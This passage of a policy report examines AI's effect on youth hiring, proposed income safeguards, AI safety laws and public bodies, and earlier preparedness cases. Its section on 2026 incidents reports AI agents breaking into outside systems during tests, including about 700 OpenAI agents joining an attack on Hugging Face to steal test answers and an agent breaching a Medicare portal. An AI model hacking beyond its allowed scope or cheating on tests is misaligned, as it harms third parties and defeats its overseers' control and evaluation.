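The most detailed American evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or do, and divided them into five groups. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. The shortfall in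 the exposed occupations is therefore

1 − 0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 19%

A year earlier, the gap was 15%. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%. Companies mostly hired fewer young people and did not dismiss more of them.

Economists at Google attributed the gap to interest rates instead of AI, according to Fortune (2026). But the gap kept widening long after rates peaked, and it remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology companies. It is also concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks rather than assist with them. However, the gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the whole gap.

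In a November report, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the nonprofit RAISE US extended the 2005–2019 trend in white-collar job growth and found 1.5 million fewer jobs than that trend predicts, or about 4.5%. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, quote the report's conclusion that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place". The size of the shortfall depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued. The report lists higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes.

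Hiring fell similarly in France. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 study for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, combined official hiring records with a survey of companies' use of AI. Between November 2022 and March 2026, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell 28% in the occupations most exposed to AI and 7.5% in the least exposed. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at about 75,000 permanent hires a year. However, young people also left permanent jobs less often, and companies that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from other companies in total employment.

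Statistics Canada found less sign of an effect. Its paper *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026) reports that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, whether or not AI could do much of the work. A later study by the agency found little evidence that AI was to blame for the decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Signal49's *AI on the Horizon* notes that hiring has also fallen in occupations with little exposure to AI, which suggests that a weak economy is part of the cause.

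Even within Canada, results differ by measure. The Bank of Canada found that unemployed people in highly exposed occupations had more trouble finding work. The Logic reports that the gap in job-finding rates between the most and least exposed workers grew from 2.2 percentage points in 2015–2019 to 13.9 in 2025. Workers in both groups lost or left jobs at nearly the same rate.

Much of the disagreement between findings from different countries arises because some studies measure total employment and others measure hiring. Suppose a company with 100 employees normally hires ten people a year and loses ten. If both numbers fall to eight, total employment stays the same but hiring falls by 20%. The starting date also affects the results. In November 2022, many companies were still hiring heavily after the pandemic, so some decline was likely even without AI. AI has probably made it harder for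 young people to enter exposed occupations in the United States and France, but nobody has a good estimate of how much of the decline it caused.

### Why a hiring slowdown is harder to answer than layoffs

A mass layoff affects identifiable workers at a particular employer on a set date. American companies with at least 100 employees must usually give 60 days' notice, so officials can visit the site and help workers apply for benefits before their wages stop.

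A graduate who can't find a job leaves no such record. In the United States she normally can't claim unemployment benefits, because these depend on past earnings. Wage insurance wouldn't help either, since she has no earlier wage to insure. No one can tell which of a hundred rejected applicants would have been hired without AI. A programme that required proof that AI was responsible would therefore exclude most of the young people in these studies.

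Many junior employees learned their profession by doing routine tasks that companies now give to AI, so the fall in hiring could lead to a shortage of experienced staff years later.

### What the proposed safeguards would pay

**Longer unemployment benefits** help people who need more time to find a new kind of job. Most American states already pay benefits for up to 26 weeks and replace roughly half of a worker's earnings, up to a limit.

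**Wage insurance** pays people who accept a lower-paid job. A scheme for older Americans displaced by foreign trade covered half the difference between their old and new wages for two years, up to a total of $10,000. A worker whose wages fell from $60,000 to $44,000 a year would have received $8,000 in the first year and the remaining $2,000 in the second.

**Retraining** programs pay for courses and sometimes for living costs during them. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), written for the consultancy McKinsey, estimates that roughly 11 million American workers (range 6 to 16 million) may have to leave declining occupations over the next decade. Only about one in seven could move with little or no retraining, and around 85% of growing jobs require a credential.

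**Cash payments to everyone**, often called universal basic income, don't require the government to decide who lost work to AI, but they are the most expensive option. Paying $1,000 a month to 260 million American adults would cost about $3.1 trillion a year, or roughly 60% of what the federal government collected in 2025.

**Taxes on AI use and public shares in AI profits** could raise money for any of the other measures. In 2025, Amodei suggested that AI companies might pay the government about 3% of their revenue from models. If that revenue were $200 billion a year, the tax would raise $6 billion, or $23 for each adult. Such a tax could pay for retraining long before it could support a basic income. A public fund could instead hold shares in AI companies and pay dividends, as Alaska has done with oil money since 1982. Alaska's dividend for all of 2025 was $1,000. In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe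 and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would promise to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits.

Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on the economy, would rather maintain full employment than rely on cash payments. Irwin and Brown describe his plan to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in care, education and public services. This would help graduates who have never worked, and it would preserve workers' power to demand better pay. But a government would need time to design the jobs and find supervisors.

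### How an automatic trigger could miss the problem

An automatic trigger starts payments when a published statistic crosses a threshold that lawmakers set in advance, so nobody has to wait for a new law. The economist Claudia Sahm proposed one for cash payments in recessions. Payments would start when the latest three-month average of the unemployment rate is at least 0.5 percentage points above the lowest such average in the previous 12 months.

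Suppose a country adopts this rule to add 13 weeks of unemployment benefits worth $500 a week. Mass layoffs then raise the average unemployment rate from 4.0% to 4.6% within six months. The 0.6-point rise triggers the extension, so each eligible worker can receive up to $6,500 more. If 400,000 people claim all 13 weeks, the extension costs $2.6 billion.

Now suppose hiring weakens slowly and unemployment rises by 0.04 points every month. The current average is then never more than

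12 × 0.04 = 0.48 points

above its lowest level in the past year. Payments never start, even though unemployment reaches 6.4% after five years. The country could fix this by adding a second trigger at one point above a fixed level of 4.0%, which the slow rise would reach after 25 months.

Even the second trigger would miss young people who return to college or stop looking for work, because official unemployment figures count only those who are searching. A trigger based on the hiring of young people would activate sooner, but it would also activate when high interest rates or a trade dispute reduced hiring. This may be acceptable for income support, since an unemployed graduate needs money whatever the cause. It matters more for retraining, because a course in a new occupation is wasteful if the old jobs return in a year.

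### What earlier programmes achieved

The closest American precedent is Trade Adjustment Assistance, which gave retraining and longer unemployment benefits to workers who lost jobs to foreign competition. A 2012 evaluation by the research firm Mathematica found that participants earned less over four years than similar unemployed workers outside the programme, and estimated the net cost to society at about $54,000 per participant.

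Benjamin Hyman used a better comparison and found a more favourable result. Government investigators decided which groups of workers qualified, and some approved more cases than others. Groups were assigned to investigators almost at random. In data on about 300,000 workers, Hyman found that approval raised a worker's earnings by about $50,000 in total over ten years, although the yearly gain had disappeared by the end. The Mathematica comparison may have understated the programme's benefits, because people who could quickly find another job had little reason to enter training.

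The programme also reached few of the people who needed it. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found that areas hit by Chinese imports received far more extra money through disability and medical benefits than through trade assistance. Congress let the programme's authority to accept new groups of workers lapse in 2022.

Training works better when it prepares people for particular local employers. Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed randomised trials of such programmes and found that they raised earnings by more than a tenth. But the programmes selected their applicants carefully, so a national scheme open to millions might raise earnings by much less.

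Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive studied the American wage insurance scheme, which covered only workers aged 50 and over, by comparing workers just above and just below the age limit. Those just old enough to qualify returned to work sooner and earned more in the long run. The researchers concluded that the scheme paid for itself. But a Canadian experiment in the 1990s, which covered 75% of lost earnings, produced only a small rise in full-time work. Neither result shows what would happen if AI reduced the number of jobs available, because wage insurance pays nothing until the worker finds a new job.

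Trials of cash payments have found small effects on work. OpenResearch gave 1,000 Americans on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years. The first results, in 2024, showed that they worked about 1.3 hours a week less than a comparison group that received $50 a month. In Finland, 2,000 unemployed people who received €560 a month worked about six days a year more than others, though a change in benefit rules during the trial makes this hard to interpret. The trials provide evidence about how individuals respond to money, but they can't test how paying a whole country would affect wages, prices and taxes.

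### The emergency payments of 2020

The pandemic tested how quickly governments can support people who suddenly lose work. In one week at the end of March 2020, more than six million Americans applied for unemployment benefits, roughly nine times the pre-pandemic weekly record. By then, Congress had added $600 a week to benefits, extended them, and created a programme for the self-employed and others who did not normally qualify.

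The law passed quickly, but payments were often slow to arrive. Many states ran their benefit systems on decades-old software, and several needed about two months to start paying under the new programme. By the summer, only about half of new claimants for regular benefits were receiving their first payment within three weeks.

Congress chose a flat $600 supplement partly because many states' old software could not calculate a percentage of each person's wages. Peter Ganong, Pascal Noel and Joseph Vavra calculated that, as a result, 76% of eligible workers could receive more in benefits than they had lost in wages. Their later work with bank records found that the supplement reduced job-finding only a little, but jobs were scarce at the time.

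Weak identity checks allowed fraud in unemployment benefits during the pandemic. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, estimated that criminals and ineligible claimants took between $100 billion and $135 billion, or 11% to 15% of all unemployment benefits paid in that period. AI-generated documents and cloned voices would make identity checks harder in a future emergency.

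Other payments went more smoothly. The US tax authority already had bank details for many households and made over 80 million one-off payments within three weeks of the law. Britain announced its furlough scheme on 20 March and opened it to employers a month later. It paid 80% of wages, up to £2,500 a month, through the existing payroll tax system. But furlough suits a temporary shutdown better than a permanent change, because it keeps people attached to jobs that AI might have ended for good.

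The new American programme is also a precedent for helping people who were never hired. It covered some applicants whose job offers had fallen through because of the pandemic. But they had to show an offer, which most graduates affected by slow hiring could not do.

| Safeguard | What must exist beforehand | Likely time to first payment | Does it help a graduate with no work history? |
|---|---|---|---|
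| Longer unemployment benefits | Software that can handle new rules and many claims | Weeks if the software works, months if it doesn't | Not under normal American rules |
| Wage insurance | A law, and records of past and current wages | Months after the law, and only once the worker has a new job | No |
| Retraining | Courses, teachers and employers who want the skills | Months to years before earnings rise | Yes |
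| Cash to everyone | Up-to-date bank and identity records | About three weeks for many households | Yes |
| Dividends from public shares in AI | A fund large enough to pay them | Years | Yes |

### What governments have done

No large economy appears to have enacted income support specifically for people who lose work to AI. Governments have mostly chosen training and better data.

In Britain, an MP asked in August 2026 what the government was doing about AI job displacement. UK Parliament's *Employment* (2026) gives the answer, which listed an AI Economics Institute, free AI courses intended to reach 10 million workers by 2030, and apprenticeships and job placements still in development. It mentioned no change to benefits. Freedman's *What's Plan B?* (2026) points out that Alan Milburn's recent report on youth unemployment assumes plenty of jobs will be available and has no alternative plan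 if AI removes them.

*Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), a paper by the French Treasury (DG Trésor), recommends public support for workers who have to change occupation. It is advice and has no legal force.

American efforts have started with counting the jobs lost to automation. Since 2025, New York State has asked employers that announce mass layoffs whether automation contributed. In the first months, no employer said that it had. Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner proposed requiring employers nationwide to report job cuts linked to AI. Either approach would miss jobs that companies never advertised. RAISE US, which co-wrote the Burning Glass report, launched in June to help workers train and move to new jobs. Companies and charities fund it, according to the Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026).

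### The case for waiting

The main argument against acting now is that nobody has found widespread job loss. Brynjolfsson and colleagues see none in their payroll data, and DG Trésor considers the total effect on employment uncertain. Ramírez and colleagues think the American economy could create more jobs in the next decade than automation replaces. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that organisations change slowly, governments will have years to see which workers need help. Genre and Parpais report that French companies expect AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years, but companies' staffing forecasts are often wrong.

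Cost is a strong objection to a permanent basic income, since most of the money would go to people who still have jobs. Retraining could also waste money by preparing people for the wrong work. For example, a government that had taught thousands of people basic programming in 2022 would have prepared them for one of the occupations AI changed most.

Generous support can also make workers slower to take new jobs. Lawrence Katz and Bruce Meyer estimated in 1990 that each additional week of American unemployment benefits lengthened unemployment by 0.16 to 0.20 weeks. By that estimate, 13 more weeks would keep a typical claimant out of work two to three weeks longer. The delay is a fairly modest drawback, and some people may use the time to find a job that suits them better.

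These objections are much weaker against preparing the systems that would pay support. An automatic trigger costs little until unemployment rises, and better benefit software would be useful in any recession. Replacing the old software takes years, so a state that starts after a wave of layoffs will probably repeat the delays of 2020. Governments can reasonably wait for evidence of lasting job loss before introducing a basic income. They have less reason to wait before extending some support to young people with no work history, because their prospects have already worsened.

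## Which AI laws and public bodies are in place

Most of the safeguards described so far depend on a law or a public body. Lawmakers have been writing AI laws since 2021, but many of the duties in them do not apply yet. A law can be in force, meaning that it legally exists, years before a duty in it becomes applicable, meaning that somebody must obey it.

The EU's AI Act has been in force since August 2024. It bans some practices, including certain kinds of manipulation, and sets duties for developers of general-purpose models and for "high-risk" uses such as sorting job applications. Companies in the high-risk group must manage risks, keep records and let people oversee the system. Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's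 *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For AI built into products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028.

| Measure | Proposed | Passed or signed | Applicable | Status in December 2026 | Months from proposal to application |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, banned practices | April 2021 | May 2024 | February 2025 | Applicable | 45 |
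| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | May 2024 | August 2025 | Applicable | 51 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | April 2021 | May 2024 | December 2027 | Postponed | 79 |
| EU AI Act, AI in regulated products | April 2021 | May 2024 | August 2028 | Postponed | 87 |
| EU Digital Omnibus, postponements | November 2025 | By July 2026 | July 2026 | In force | 8 |
| California, SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | Applicable | 12 |
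| New York, RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025, amended March 2026 | January 2027 | Signed | 22 |
| Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act | By May 2026 | July 2026 | January 2027, audits from January 2028 | Signed | At least 7, audits at least 19 |
| US, AI Whistleblower Protection Act | May 2025 | – | – | Pending | Over 18 so far |
| US, AI Incident Reporting Act | June 2026 | – | – | Pending | Over 5 so far |
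| US, FRONTIER Act | July 2026 | – | – | Pending | Over 4 so far |
| China, rules for generative AI | April 2023 | July 2023 | August 2023 | Applicable | 4 |
| China, general AI law | – | – | – | Planned | – |

The EU took 37 months to agree on the AI Act and 8 months to postpone its most demanding part. The table understates how long California took, because the legislature had already passed a stricter bill in 2024, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. Counting from that bill, California took 23 months. The three pending American bills expire when the new Congress begins in January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

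Even the quicker laws are slow compared with AI progress. IFP reports that the length of the software engineering tasks AI can complete doubles roughly every seven months. At that rate, it grows about threefold in the 12 months SB 53 took and about ninefold in the 22 months the RAISE Act will have taken.

China's rules for generative AI took four months because its internet regulator could write them without waiting for a parliament. The regulator softened the rules after publishing the first draft. A general AI law has been slower. The Chinese cabinet put one on its legislative plans in 2023 and 2024 but did not submit a draft. On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026).

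### What the laws require

The three American state laws all rely on a safety framework that the developer writes itself. Their main duties fall on companies that earn more than $500 million a year and have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. These companies must publish and follow a framework that describes how they test for and address catastrophic risks and how they protect unreleased model weights. Illinois and California define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

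SB 53 sets no minimum standard for the framework. According to an official analysis for the California State Assembly, developers only have to explain whether and how they manage these risks. A company that promises little therefore has little to comply with. If it promises more, it may face a dispute over what it meant. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, describes an early example involving the release of GPT-5.3-Codex. Illinois goes further than the other two states and requires an independent audit every year from 2028. The company must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

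The state fines are small. California's limit is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company fully covered and a much smaller share for the largest. New York's legislature originally set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the March amendment cut these to $1 million and $3 million. The EU's rules for general-purpose models allow fines of up to 3% of revenue, or $600 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue.

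The threshold of 10²⁶ operations may already be too high. Kaplan wrote in December that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer operations. A model below the threshold is not a frontier model under SB 53, however capable it is. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, so the EU's stricter duties cover more models.

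Incident reports are meant to help officials learn of failures that a company might prefer to keep quiet. California gives companies 15 days to report an incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. Illinois also requires a warning within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. CalMatters (2025) reports that the public cannot obtain the contents of California's incident reports through records requests. The state's emergency office shares the reports with legislators and the governor, sometimes with passages removed. From 2027 it must also publish an anonymized yearly summary.

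An employee may know about a danger that the company has not reported. SB 53 bars companies from punishing staff who tell the authorities about a catastrophic danger, but it mainly protects people whose job is to assess or manage such risks. An engineer on another team who found the same danger might not be covered. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover reports of security weaknesses, illegal conduct and dangers to the public across the United States.

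Liability gives developers a reason to prevent harms that no regulator has thought of, because they may have to pay for the damage. EU governments have until 9 December 2026 to apply a directive that treats software as a product. Someone injured by a defective AI system could then claim compensation without proving that its maker was careless. In Illinois, by contrast, only the attorney general can enforce the new safety law.

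Insurers could reward careful developers with lower premiums, but they need records of past losses to set a price. Since January 2026, many American insurers have instead been able to use standard clauses that exclude generative AI from business liability policies. A catastrophe could also cost more than a developer owns. Congress dealt with a similar problem in nuclear power by requiring operators to carry insurance and share the cost of a large accident, but no AI law in the table does this.

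### What the laws would have revealed in 2026

OpenAI's July breach was the first serious test of California's SB 53, and the law did not require the company to report it. In the breach, about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. An official from the state's emergency office said at a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

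The reason is SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury, and the theft of the test answers caused neither. Deception by a model to escape its developer's monitoring can count without an injury, but only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and occurred outside a test designed to provoke it. IFP concludes that the RAISE Act would not have forced OpenAI to disclose the breach either.

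A lower threshold would not have produced an immediate warning. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own tests. The 72-hour limit in Illinois starts when a developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred, so it would have started only once OpenAI had traced the intrusion. Reporting laws work much better if developers also have to monitor their models well.

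SB 53 requires large developers to send the emergency office a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. Such a summary might have described the danger of an escape beforehand, but officials would not have learned from it that one was under way.

Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models broke into real systems during security tests. SB 53 probably didn't require Anthropic to report them, since nobody was hurt and the company found no attempt at concealment. In June, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, but the Australian government didn't learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A 72-hour report to New York or Illinois officials might not have reached the Australian government.

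On 22 August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to cover the monitoring of models during training and testing (Goryachev, 2026, *OpenAI Asks California to Strengthen SB 53*). The company had opposed the original bill a year earlier.

Two of the pending federal bills would fill part of the gap. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report critical safety incidents to the government within 72 hours, to say in those reports whether internal use was involved, and to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the risks from internal use. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require a report when an internal model shows, unprompted, that it can substantially speed up AI research. This would give officials early notice of the automated AI R&D that supporters of pacing worry about most.

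### Federal override and the case for lighter rules

Some members of Congress want to replace the state laws or stop states from enforcing them. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports that Republicans renewed the effort that November. In December 2025, President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, because an executive order cannot repeal them.

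The 2026 proposals offered more in return for overriding state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would have overridden state laws for three years. In July, both backed the FRONTIER Act, which would set national rules on independent audits, incident reports and catastrophic risk. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September Senate draft that went further, combining an override with a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models.

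The main argument for a federal override of state AI laws is that companies should not have to follow many different sets of rules. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that such a patchwork has already proved costly and confusing for earlier digital technologies. He would accept a federal framework if it replaced the state laws. In a November article, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, he adds that any bill must survive a veto from a president who prefers light rules. He sees this as a chance to address the main concerns without holding back innovation.

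Others defend light rules. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. A law requiring a particular safety test could become useless once models learned to recognise the test. If developers must instead publish and follow a framework, they can change their tests, but they can also choose easy ones.

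Vague laws cause problems too. When New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act, she objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She had already agreed on changes with the legislature, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that these brought the law closer to California's. The EU delayed its high-risk duties for a similar reason. European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that tell companies how to meet those duties. A small firm that complied in August 2026 might have had to redo the work once the standards came out.

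This is a reasonable case for postponing the high-risk duties, although job applicants will have to wait another 16 months for protection. The case for postponing incident reports is much weaker, because a company does not need a technical standard to tell officials that its AI agents have broken into another company's systems.

The patchwork argument is also fairly weak for frontier developers. The three state laws have nearly identical definitions and requirements, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, and OpenAI has endorsed them as the basis for a national standard. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day limit. The argument is stronger for ordinary businesses, which may face different state rules on hiring, insurance or chatbots.

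Congress could also override state AI laws before the duties they impose have had any effect. If it suspended those laws for three years from early 2027, Illinois could not require its first audits until 2030. Companies would face no audits in the meantime unless the federal law required them, as the FRONTIER Act would.

Congress looks unlikely to pass an AI law quickly. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI development but expected a slow process. That same month, some House Democrats asked the Speaker to delay a recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. In Illinois, by contrast, the House passed a bill on frontier AI transparency and safety unanimously and the Senate passed it almost unanimously, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois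 Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

### The staff, money and powers of public bodies

Governments need people who can understand the reports that these laws produce, and in the United States this work falls mainly to CAISI. Congress set aside up to $10 million to expand it in 2026. IFP recommends at least $84 million a year and a staff of 184, and the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, has suggested $50 million to $100 million.

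IFP considers CAISI's independence more important than its size. It wants CAISI to report directly to a senior White House or cabinet official, place its own staff inside AI companies, and pay those companies for safety work. CAISI currently tests unreleased American models only if their developers agree. Developers can legally refuse, and CAISI cannot block a release whatever its tests find.

Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year, roughly what the Institute for Progress wants for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its measurements of AI models' hacking ability are among the best public evidence on the subject. But it also depends on companies' cooperation and has no legal power to demand access to a model.

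The European AI Office has over 125 staff. It can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself and, since August 2026, fine companies that break the rules. It is too early to judge how well the office will use these powers. Its staff also have to support the rest of the AI Act, so only some of them work on the most capable models.

American states are building their own small regulators. New York's law creates an office within the state's financial regulator that can write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois can charge large developers for the cost of supervising them. Similar fees would be useful for CAISI because its budget would not depend entirely on Congress each year, but a regulator funded by a few companies may become reluctant to upset them.

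### Whether anyone has rehearsed an emergency

No government appears to have published and rehearsed a plan for a general AI emergency, such as agents spreading through hospital computers in several countries. Officials would need to know who can order a developer to shut down a model, which essential services depend on it, and whom to call in other governments. They would also need to know what to do if the agents were running on an open-weight model with no developer to call.

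In June 2024, the US cyber security agency CISA held an exercise in which more than 50 specialists from government and industry responded to an imagined attack on an AI system. The exercise led to a playbook, published in January 2025, on how companies and agencies should share information. The playbook is voluntary and covers attacks on AI systems better than attacks carried out by them.

Britain has started with scenarios of five plausible futures, which the Government Office for Science published in July 2026, according to Aldane's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*. Departments can use them to check whether a policy on, say, unemployment benefits would still work if AI advanced quickly. The scenarios do not set out who would do what in an emergency. In December, the Institute for Government, a British think tank, was still urging ministers to prepare, in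 *Five ways the government needs to be ready for AI disruption*.

IFP wants CAISI to write a plan with AI companies for the "day after" a sudden jump in capabilities, and expects the planning to be more useful than the written plan.

In June, an American order barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, and the company ended up switching both off for everyone. A short exercise with the company would probably have exposed this problem in advance. Such rehearsals are quick and cheap, and a government could run its first one within a few months, without a new law.

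### International steps and what they bind anyone to do

Most of the new international bodies can advise governments but not direct them. The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts in 2025, and the panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a co-chair of the panel, said AI capabilities were outpacing "both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt", according to the United Nations (2026). The first full report is due in 2027.

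The panel has no binding authority, and Dickinson's *AI explained* describes its role as scientific rather than regulatory. It is probably most useful to countries that can't test frontier models themselves, since the United States and China have about 90% of the computing power in the world's leading AI supercomputers. The panel also found more than 40 sets of AI rules and ethical guidelines worldwide, but few had been tested to see whether they worked.

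On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Governments are not obliged to act on his call. Even if they agreed on a treaty by November 2027, it would bind only the countries that ratified it, and many of those would then have to pass their own laws before companies had to change anything.

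Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promise to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing of AI systems "where appropriate", so a company that decides testing isn't appropriate can skip it without breaking its promise. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk.

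The alerts could still be useful, because incident reports under state laws go to state officials, while a breach can affect people anywhere. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, so a French hospital might hear about a dangerous incident at one of them within days. It could not expect the same from Google or Meta, which did not sign, or from the American and Chinese governments.

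## Whether governments prepare before a crisis or after it

International safety rules usually follow a disaster, even when experts have warned of the danger for years. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), from the British foreign policy institute Chatham House, cites the Chernobyl nuclear accident and the 2008 financial crisis as examples. Governments have sometimes acted before a disaster, and those cases suggest what would make preparation for AI more likely.

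### Four earlier warnings

Many computer programs stored years as two digits, which made 2000 indistinguishable from 1900. The American programmer Bob Bemer warned about this in 1971, but most organisations left the repairs until the second half of the 1990s. American companies and public agencies then spent about $100 billion, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Critics think much of the work was unnecessary, since Italy and Russia did far less and also had few failures. The fixed date made the spending easy to justify, and a company that ignored the problem would mostly have harmed itself.

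The damage to the ozone layer had no fixed date. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in 1987, two years after British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. A few companies made most of the gases, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell substitutes.

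Banks had more to lose from early action, because funding more of their lending with shareholders' money would have made them safer but lowered returns in good years. A few economists warned about the risks, but Congress did not pass its main reform, the Dodd-Frank Act, until 22 months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008.

| Case | Warning before the main harm | Fixed deadline? | Cost of preparing | Who would have paid | When most action came |
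|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2000 problem | Nearly 30 years | Yes | About $100 billion in the US | Owners of the computers | In the last five years before the deadline |
| Ozone layer | 13 years before the treaty | No, until the treaty set one | Moderate, because substitutes were coming | Chemical companies and their customers | After visible damage, but before much illness |
| Bank regulation | About three years | No | Lower returns for banks | Shareholders and borrowers | After the crisis |
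| COVID-19 | Over 15 years, counting from the SARS outbreak | No | Small compared with the damage | Taxpayers | During the pandemic |

AI is most like the pandemic case because nobody knows when a dangerous capability will spread, and taxpayers would have to fund many of the defences. Replacing the internet's encryption is closer to the year 2000 problem, because the new standards already exist and organisations can set a date for adopting them. Anthropic and OpenAI gave the first half of 2027 as their date in a joint statement on 5 December. Four cases are too few to prove which conditions matter most, but they suggest that governments should set dates for AI safeguards wherever they can.

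### How well a ranking predicted the pandemic

In October 2019, the Global Health Security Index scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 on how well they could prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States came first with 83.5 and Britain second with 77.9. New Zealand was 35th with 54.

Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*, compared the index's ranking of 36 mostly rich countries with a ranking based on their cases, deaths, tests and recoveries up to 15 May 2020. In the second ranking, New Zealand came first, the United States 32nd and Britain 35th. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.41, so countries that the index rated highly tended to do worse in the pandemic.

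This early comparison had serious flaws. New Zealand's recovery rate came out at 124%, which is impossible, while Britain's was below 1%. The pandemic had also reached countries at different times. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that among the larger EU countries and Britain, a higher score early on went with more deaths per person (a correlation of 0.52). By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 a higher score went with fewer deaths (−0.55).

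Well-prepared countries can also look worse because they record more of their deaths and have older populations. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* corrected for both. At 300 days after a country's first case, a 10% higher preparedness score was associated with about 3% more reported deaths, a difference that could be chance. After both corrections, it was associated with about 10% fewer deaths, although the margin of error just included no difference.

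A later study in *BMJ Global Health* also found fewer excess deaths in better-prepared countries, according to CIDRAP's *Study finds strong link between pandemic preparedness and fewer COVID deaths*. Staff of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helps produce the index, co-wrote the study, so they had an interest in a favourable result. Even in this analysis, 62 countries did better than the United States. The study attributed this to a disorganised American response, in which states followed different rules and officials gave inconsistent advice.

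The index therefore measured something useful, but a country with excellent laboratories could still use them badly. The GHS Index's *Africa Making Progress on Health Security* now warns that the index "should not be used as a predictive model".

### Why prevention wins few votes

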